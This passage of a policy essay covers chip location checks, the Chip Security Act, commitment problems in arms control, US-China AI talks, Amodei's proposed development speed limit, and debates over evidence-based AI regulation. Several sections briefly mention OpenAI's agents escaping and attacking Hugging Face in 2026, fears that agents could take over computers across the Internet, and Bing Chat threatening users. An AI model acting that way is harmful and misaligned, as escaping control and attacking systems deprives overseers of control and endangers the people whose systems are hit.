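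A smuggler's customer in China has no such reason to cooperate. It cannot buy from Nvidia openly, and installing the software would reveal the smuggled chips. The requirement would not help with chips that smugglers had already moved to China, but it may still help with chips that a neocloud diverts after installing the software, because those chips would stop reporting or reply too slowly.

The software monitored more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia made its announcement, roughly a quarter of the number that smugglers may have sent to China in two years. Nvidia gave no timetable and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, announced no penalties for companies that refused. The requirement covers only neoclouds, not the distributors and resellers who can divert chips before a neocloud receives them. Nvidia said it would keep inspecting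 customers' sites after delivery, which could catch some of these diversions.

A law could extend the checks to all exporters and punish those that ignore them. It would also reduce a conflict of interest, since Nvidia loses any customer that its own software exposes. The Chip Security Act would at least require companies to report what they find.

### The satellite rules of 1998

The argument about lost sales has a precedent that also involved China and the annual defence bill. In the 1990s, American companies often launched commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, investigators accused two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, of giving Chinese engineers advice that could also improve missiles. In October 1998 Congress responded by moving communications satellites to the State Department's list of munitions, so exporting them required the same kind of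 licence as exporting weapons.

The rules covered parts as well as complete satellites, even in sales to allies. Some buyers looked for suppliers who did not need American permission. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, built satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share over the following decade. The rules gave customers a new reason to leave, but they were probably not the only cause, because European companies were already becoming stronger.

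Congress did not let the president relax the rules until January 2013, and the changes took effect in 2014. By then the government had spent years studying the damage to American industry. The rules had been adopted quickly after a scandal and had become hard to change, a kind of entrenchment people usually attribute to technology.

Huang makes a similar argument about chips. He told Congress that keeping Nvidia out of China would give the Chinese company Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its products, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (2026) reports. This is mainly an argument against the existing export ban rather than location checks, which do not decide which countries can buy chips. But buyers elsewhere might also prefer a chip that does not report to an American company, even if it is slower.

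Supporters think that location checks would have the opposite effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous licences that help smugglers. It says that BIS could safely approve more sales if it could see where chips went. This is plausible, and Rudometkin's reaction suggests that some sellers would accept tracking in return for more exports. But the argument fails if Congress adds tracking without making exports easier, or if BIS doesn't issue the extra licences.

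Location checks also burden the buyer less than satellite licensing did. A satellite company could wait months for a licence and lose a contract, whereas a timing check takes a fraction of a second and Nvidia's software is free. The satellite precedent is therefore a stronger argument against slow, sweeping licence requirements, such as the November rule for five countries, than against location checks.

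### The defence bill of December 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the Chip Security Act had been in Congress for more than a year. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House had passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), so the two chambers had to agree on a final text.

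A scandal then increased support for the chip bills. At the end of October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her but said he did not believe she was a spy, and Beijing rejected the allegation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported growing support for all three bills. By the end of November, House leaders of both parties had supported adding chip restrictions to the final text of the defense bill.

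This gave lawmakers a reason to return to a bill they could have passed a year earlier, but it provided no new evidence about whether location checks work. The escape of OpenAI's agents had similarly revived interest in reporting rules that summer. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), an opinion piece about the risk to the chip industry, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued against including the chip measures in the defense bill.

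The Act was still not law on 3 December, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed the chip measures for the first time. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave at least a couple of them up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. A year earlier, another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the final defence bill after Huang met President Trump.

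Supporters had a deadline, but they could try again if they missed it. If negotiators left the Act out of the defence bill, it would lapse with the old Congress on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then control both chambers, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, had said he strongly supported the Senate's chip provisions. But Trump could veto a separate bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that the president would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

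At Epoch's growth rate, passing the same requirement three months later would leave about 35 per cent more computing power uncovered. Waiting a year for the next defence bill would more than triple the uncovered amount. In either case, Nvidia could reduce that amount without waiting for Congress by requiring more customers to use its software, including the distributors and resellers who handle chips before they reach a data centre.

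## 2023 to 2026: AI agreements and the balance of power

Chips that report their location could help governments check compliance with an AI treaty, but the governments would have to agree on one first. Some researchers think the United States and China can reach an agreement only while neither is far ahead. A *power asymmetry*, a large difference in what two states can do or threaten, would leave the stronger one with little reason to bargain. The history of arms control supports this view only in part. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but neither had promised the other any externally verifiable limit on AI.

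### Why a country may reject a deal that would benefit it

The commitment problem that hampered the atomic talks of 1946 also arises when one side expects to grow stronger, because that side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon used this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to help explain why countries sometimes fight when both would do better by dividing what they are fighting over. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several causes of war that seem different all stem from large, rapid shifts in power.

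Suppose countries A and B have to divide something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The winner takes everything in both years, and the war costs each side 10. A can therefore expect 150 from fighting (80 per cent of 200, minus 10), and B can expect 30. Both would be better off if A took 80 each year and B took 20, because A would end up with 160 and B with 40.

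But B is growing stronger, and next year it will have an 80 per cent chance of winning. It could then expect 70 from a war over that year's 100, so it will not settle for 20, whatever it promised. That leaves A with at most 30 next year. Even if B hands over the whole 100 this year, A gets no more than 130, less than the 150 it can expect from attacking now. So A attacks, although the two countries know of a division they would both prefer to war.

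A smaller shift would allow a deal. If B's chance of winning rose only to 30 per cent, A could expect 60 from fighting next year, so B would have to offer A at least that much. B could then keep the peace by giving A a little over 90 this year.

Better information would not help in the first example, because A and B already know everything about their situation. Inspectors could tell A that B had broken its promise, but they could not make B keep it. Fearon added that bargaining is harder still when a concession changes the balance of power, as when a country gives up strategically important territory. Giving another country advanced AI chips is a similar concession, because that country can use them to become stronger.

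Rival AI powers would be more likely to turn to export bans, sabotage or faster development than to war, but the reasoning is the same. A government that expects AI to make its rival much stronger has a reason to hold the rival back now rather than rely on a promise to share the benefits later.

### Rules made before anyone knows who will lead

People may be more willing to accept fair rules when they do not know who would gain from unfair ones. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this argument about constitutions in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Forethought's example of the United States and China dividing future resources depends on the same kind of uncertainty.

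In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues applied the idea to AI companies, proposing that they promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now a little over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned.

To use invented numbers, suppose a company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of one day earning $3 trillion a year, and promises to give away 20 per cent of anything above $1 trillion. If it succeeds, it will owe $400 billion a year, but at a 1 per cent chance of success the promise has an expected cost of only $4 billion a year. If the company waited until it was sure of the money, the same promise would cost a hundred times as much.

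Companies have an advantage over countries here because courts can enforce contracts. But a company may still be able to change its promise. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, by which time very large profits seemed much more likely. Someone may sign a fair agreement because the outcome is uncertain, but they lose that reason to keep it once the uncertainty has gone.

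### Testing both views on three treaties

There are also reasons to think agreement can come later. Rivals with roughly equal forces can make equal concessions, as the superpowers did in SALT I after the Soviet Union caught up in missiles. A dominant state can pay weaker ones to accept its rules, or threaten them if they refuse. And the leading state may want limits if it comes to fear the technology itself.

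The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came from an arms race in which everyone knew who the leaders were. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and the United States could afford to build the most, though Congress was reluctant to pay for them. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them unfinished. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each, and Japan 315,000. The delegates based these limits on their countries' existing fleets. American codebreakers had also read the telegrams in which the Japanese government told its negotiators how far they could give way.

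Hughes's offer also eased the commitment problem. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so a government that broke the treaty would have gained nothing for a long time, and the others could have responded. Governments instead competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later.

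The Outer Space Treaty is better evidence for early agreement. When governments began signing it in January 1967, nobody had landed on the Moon, and neither superpower could be certain of getting there first. They agreed that no country could claim territory in space, put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon, so whoever lost the race would have some protection from the winner. But they also gave up little, because missiles on the ground could already do most of what an orbiting bomb could. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which tried to set terms for sharing the Moon's resources. By then it was easier to guess who would be able to exploit those resources, though the agreement also placed greater demands on its members.

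The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was openly unequal. It allowed nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out much of the text together because both feared the spread of the bomb. They offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power and a promise to negotiate disarmament, and many of those countries could also rely on a superpower's military protection. Most of the world joined. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left in 2003.

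Of the three treaties, only the Outer Space Treaty depended much on uncertainty about who would win. The United States and China may therefore still be able to reach an agreement after one of them takes the lead. The commitment problem is a more serious obstacle, because the conditions that eased it in these treaties are mostly missing from AI. Software can change much faster than a fleet, advanced AI has great immediate value, and no stronger power can protect or punish the two leaders.

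Fear of a technology can also lead to an agreement that nobody can enforce. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because such weapons were cheap enough to help weaker countries. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

### How far apart the United States and China are

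American companies have the most capable models, but estimates of their lead range from about four months to a year. The table below compares an estimate by Amodei with the earlier measures of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. That lag is a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. Amodei's estimate comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a site that republishes work from other outlets.

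| Estimate | American lead | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months on average | Compares open with closed models |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Compares open with closed models |
| Barry, an index of many tests | 6 to 7 months | Compares one open model with earlier closed ones |
| Amodei, all frontier models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | He runs an American company and favours export controls |

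These estimates mostly compare published models. If American companies hold back their best models, as Anthropic has recently done, public tests will make their lead look smaller than it is. Distillation might have the same effect if it improves Chinese models' results on common tests more than on unfamiliar tasks.

The gap in computing power appears larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent, though their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending his government's chip policy in November 2026, said Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

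*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the United States outspends China on AI. It puts expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion and private American investment at $110 billion. These figures are close, but they are not comparable because the American one leaves out public money.

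The gap between American and Chinese models may soon grow. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, some overseas data centres need American permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that the rule could delay Z.ai's next major model from November into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could each take more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese companies less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

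If rough equality makes agreement easier, the next year or two may be a worse time to negotiate than 2026 was. But the opportunity could return if Chinese chips improve. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be a critical year for finding out whether those chips can support long training runs.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England warning that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain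 refused.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI when they met at the White House in late September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for defusing serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the American announcement, notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

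According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are sensible subjects for rivals to discuss, because neither country gains if a criminal gang acquires such weapons. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

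Bessent announced in early November that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether officials held a working session that month.

The best-known result came when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. Under that rule, an army could let AI choose individual targets as long as a general approved the operation.

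VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

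According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting and said in the same press conference that whoever won the AI race would win. He also said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. A government can want both safety rules and victory, but if it expects victory to be decisive, it will find it hard to persuade its rival that it will keep to the rules when it is about to win.

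In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted the relationship could support much more than the September agreement. He thought cooperation was harder because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up. If he is right, being nearly equal can discourage rivals from reaching an agreement as well as encourage them, because both still hope to win.

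### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

While the governments were preparing for the September summit, Amodei, a company executive, proposed going further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the attack might take over computers across the Internet.

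Amodei said that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two would be very useful. His plan had three parts:

1. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law made this difficult.
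3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

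The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. He therefore wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This makes the plan safer for the United States but gives China a commitment problem, since it would accept limits while its rival kept the lead and the means to extend it. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

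### The proposed speed limit

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible American law. Its most unusual provision was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trained a new frontier model. During that time the company could use the model for some safety work, but not to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

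NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish report, describes the other four parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of the models they used internally and those they sold, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could stop a company from training or using a very capable model that failed safety standards.

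A simple calculation shows what a waiting period might do. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to develop at the present speed of research, and every later model requires the same amount of research. Each new model doubles the speed of research once researchers are allowed to use it. During a waiting period, they keep using the best model already available to them. These assumptions are invented and ignore shortages of chips and electricity. The table shows the day on which each model would be finished.

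| Waiting period | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 | 233 |
| 14 days | 120 | 187 | 224 | 246 | 261 |
| 60 days | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 | 330 |
| 90 days | 120 | 225 | 285 | 330 | 360 |

Without a waiting period, the gaps between models shrink from two months to about a week. With a 60-day waiting period, people still have a month to study the fourth model before the fifth arrives. But progress keeps accelerating, because each model eventually becomes available for research. The waiting period slows recursive self-improvement without stopping it, and an agency would have to extend the wait as models improved.

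Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company said the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Earlier in November, the evaluation group METR had found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

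Other companies did not necessarily wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, but OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, as 刘 reports. A law would remove the commercial penalty for being the only careful company, but an American law would not bind Chinese companies. In the example, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the fifth model by three or four months, which would use up much of a six-month lead over China but a smaller share of a twelve-month lead.

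Several critics distrust the people who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed in September with Amodei that competition was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The November proposal partly addresses his objection by calling for a law. That call worried Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, for a different reason. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Amodei's testers and evaluators would not remove this danger, because someone has to choose them.

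Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts Amodei's assumption that careful management can make AI safe. He also argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence first encourages its competitors to build it faster, even if they also copy its good practices. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a ban is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first, a problem his own speed limit would also leave unsolved.

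### Can a crisis reopen the way to agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a disaster may make agreement possible after ordinary diplomacy has failed. They wrote in March 2026 that coordination on AI was close to impossible, because the United States and China put national advantage first and private companies had far more money and expertise than their regulators. A crisis could make doing nothing more damaging and let leaders overrule opponents. But they warn that such an opportunity soon passes, and that unprepared governments may adopt bad rules.

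Their best case is the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The G20 group of large economies became the main forum for coordinating the response, governments turned an existing body into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that all the major economies suffered at once, that experts understood how the crisis was spreading, and that central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. An AI accident that hurt only one country, or that two countries blamed on each other, would meet few of these conditions.

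The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 is a weaker case. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but even by the paper's account, little international governance followed. According to the paper, the attack helped clarify which targets states should leave alone, though governments had already developed the relevant UN norms by 2015. The attack was also avoidable, because Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier.

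Covid-19 shows that even an enormous crisis may not lead countries to cooperate. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the full toll range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization tried to coordinate a response, but governments mostly chose their own policies.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident, which the paper mentions only briefly, is a closer parallel to the AI incident channel. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. By September, countries had adopted a convention that required them to report accidents whose radiation might cross a border. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already gave them somewhere to negotiate. But the convention dealt with warnings after an accident, and countries did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of power reactors until 1994.

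These cases show that a crisis can make an agreement possible again, but not how often this happens, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. Tan's model also suggests that a smaller disaster might not stop a race if being first remained just as valuable.

The attack on Hugging Face is some recent evidence for the theory. The American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel about two months after the attack became public, and Triolo told VOA that a similar break-in would be a likely reason to use it. However, the attack may not have caused the agreement, because the September summit also dealt with trade and the wider relationship between the countries.

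Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty texts, setting up contacts between experts and giving AI safety institutes emergency powers before a crisis comes. Most of this would cost little if no crisis occurred. With these preparations, a late agreement would also depend less on what frightened officials could write in a few weeks.

### What governments could check today

Any agreement reached now would have to rely mostly on existing ways of checking it.

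| Promise | What another country could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| To give warning of serious incidents | Whether a warning came before an incident became public | Incidents that stay secret |
| To keep humans in military decisions | Very little | Whether a person decided or just approved a machine's choice |
| To wait before using a new model in AI research | Company records, if evaluators could see them and share their findings | Use at companies without evaluators |
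| To limit very large training runs | The size of major data centres, from satellite pictures | What the chips are doing, and work divided among smaller sites |

The incident channel needs the least checking, because both countries have some interest in using it. But Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can only pass on warnings it receives. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, and technical staff would have to run the channel.

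A promise about military AI is much harder to check than the limits on battleships were. An army can change its software in minutes, and the same drone can fly with or without a person making the decisions. Inspectors could examine procedures and records in peacetime, but an army is unlikely to show a rival how its weapons select targets.

Evaluators inside a company could check whether it had kept to a waiting period by looking at which models its researchers had used. METR already has this kind of access at Anthropic. No comparable arrangement lets American evaluators into Chinese companies or Chinese evaluators into American ones, and Wilkinson and colleagues think China could not accept outsiders examining its models' weights and training. The Soviet Union refused inspections for decades before it accepted them, so this could change, but probably not within a 90-day waiting period.

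Satellites can find large data centres from their buildings, power supplies and cooling equipment. But a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from above as one answering customers' questions, just as a missile carrying one warhead can look the same from outside as one carrying several. Location verification would help inspectors find the chips but not determine what the chips were computing.

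In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to fill this gap. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and the company would later have to show inspectors a training history that matched. Inspectors could check this history by repeating small parts of the training, without watching all of it. The method would need chips that kept these records securely, and neither country has required its companies to use them.

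## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over waiting for evidence about AI

Governments have to decide that AI is dangerous enough to justify limits before they can agree on any. Since 2024, American researchers, companies and politicians have argued about how much evidence that decision requires. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided some evidence of the danger. Developers changed their plans within weeks, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December.

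### The case for holding back

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills now. Rinehart argues that regulators, like companies considering an investment, have an option to wait, and that they waste it if they make a rule hastily.

He adds that AI is already regulated. Federal bodies have more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, and courts and agencies can apply existing consumer protection and discrimination law. This answer is good for familiar harms such as fraud but weaker for new dangers. On existential risks, Rinehart says only that detection matters more than prevention and that any rules should be federal. He does not estimate *h*, the chance that an action becomes impossible during the wait, so his argument includes the main benefit of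 waiting but not the main risk.

In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of some general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. But he feared that early rules would lock society into "some suboptimal dynamic". For example, open-weight models might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, in which case rules that discouraged these models could cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent. Ball admitted that open models might instead turn out to be terrible. Until people know more, he would take only small steps, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

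The satellite export rules of 1998 support Ball's fear, since Congress took more than a decade to let the president relax them. But a bad arrangement can also become entrenched when there are no rules.

### Rules that would produce evidence

The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for better evidence may be unprepared or no longer able to prevent the harm.

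In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that the dilemma applies much more to substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, than to process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they supply the missing information.

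Companies may keep evidence of AI risks to themselves. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Even when nobody hides anything, a good record can mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

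Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government AI institute. Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary registration practically negligible, which is reasonable because only a few companies would have to fill in a form. Outside assessments need scarce experts and would be a heavier burden, though several large developers had already promised to carry them out.

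Casper and colleagues also warn that calls for evidence can be used to delay action. They print a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing an AI bill next to a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, and invite readers to guess which is which. Similar wording does not prove bad faith, however. Their criticism of a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors is more specific. The article called for strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies, and set out four milestones for research. Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague for anyone to know when researchers had reached them, and five of the article's 17 authors had not disclosed their links to companies.

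Bommasani's later work is much closer to their position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended transparency, outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Some of the same researchers wrote in *Science* that summer that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

### Preparing to regulate

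Winter and Bullock call their plan to prepare now and hold back on heavy rules "radical optionality", and they would spend almost any amount of public money on the preparation. Their main proposals are:

- **Reporting:** The government would restore the kind of reporting rule that it dropped under President Trump. That rule would have required only about five companies to send an email every few months.
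- **Auditing:** Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.
- **Whistleblowers:** Employees could report a serious danger to a federal agency without fear of punishment, even if nobody had broken a law.
- **Flexible rules:** An agency would define "frontier model" and update the definition. Some rules would take effect only after a stated event.
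- **Testing and sharing:** Government experts would test models before release and exchange results with allies.
- **Security:** The government would publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft.

The government would also need to hire skilled people. Bullock (2026) notes in AI Frontiers that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

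If AI progress stalls, much of this capacity may go unused. Winter and Bullock reply that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted would be worth the money, because the possible benefits are so large. But this does not help a government choose between measures, since almost any proposal could be justified the same way. A 5 per cent chance of a very small improvement also may not justify a large budget.

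Governments might also misuse the capacity, and Bullock says he cannot promise that no one would abuse the new powers. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, making it harder for the agency to build an expert, independent staff. An agency can also use its powers to prevent regulation. Two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law could override state AI laws such as Colorado's.

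Another reader pointed out that someone still has to decide when to use the capacity. Rules that take effect when a specified event occurs would settle part of that decision in advance.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, costly models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

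Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Bommasani and colleagues published the group's final report in June 2025. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. Newsom had asked experts to gather the evidence and then acted on their advice, so his veto was not an excuse to do nothing. But the delay lasted a year, and SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed bill because it did not let the state stop a dangerous release.

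SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but Winter and Bullock note that its additional protections apply only to employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing catastrophic risks. Ball supported SB 53 after opposing SB 1047. New "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had impressed him.

### The attempts to stop state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that neither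 this order nor the administration's later proposals were statutes. EPIC argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws.

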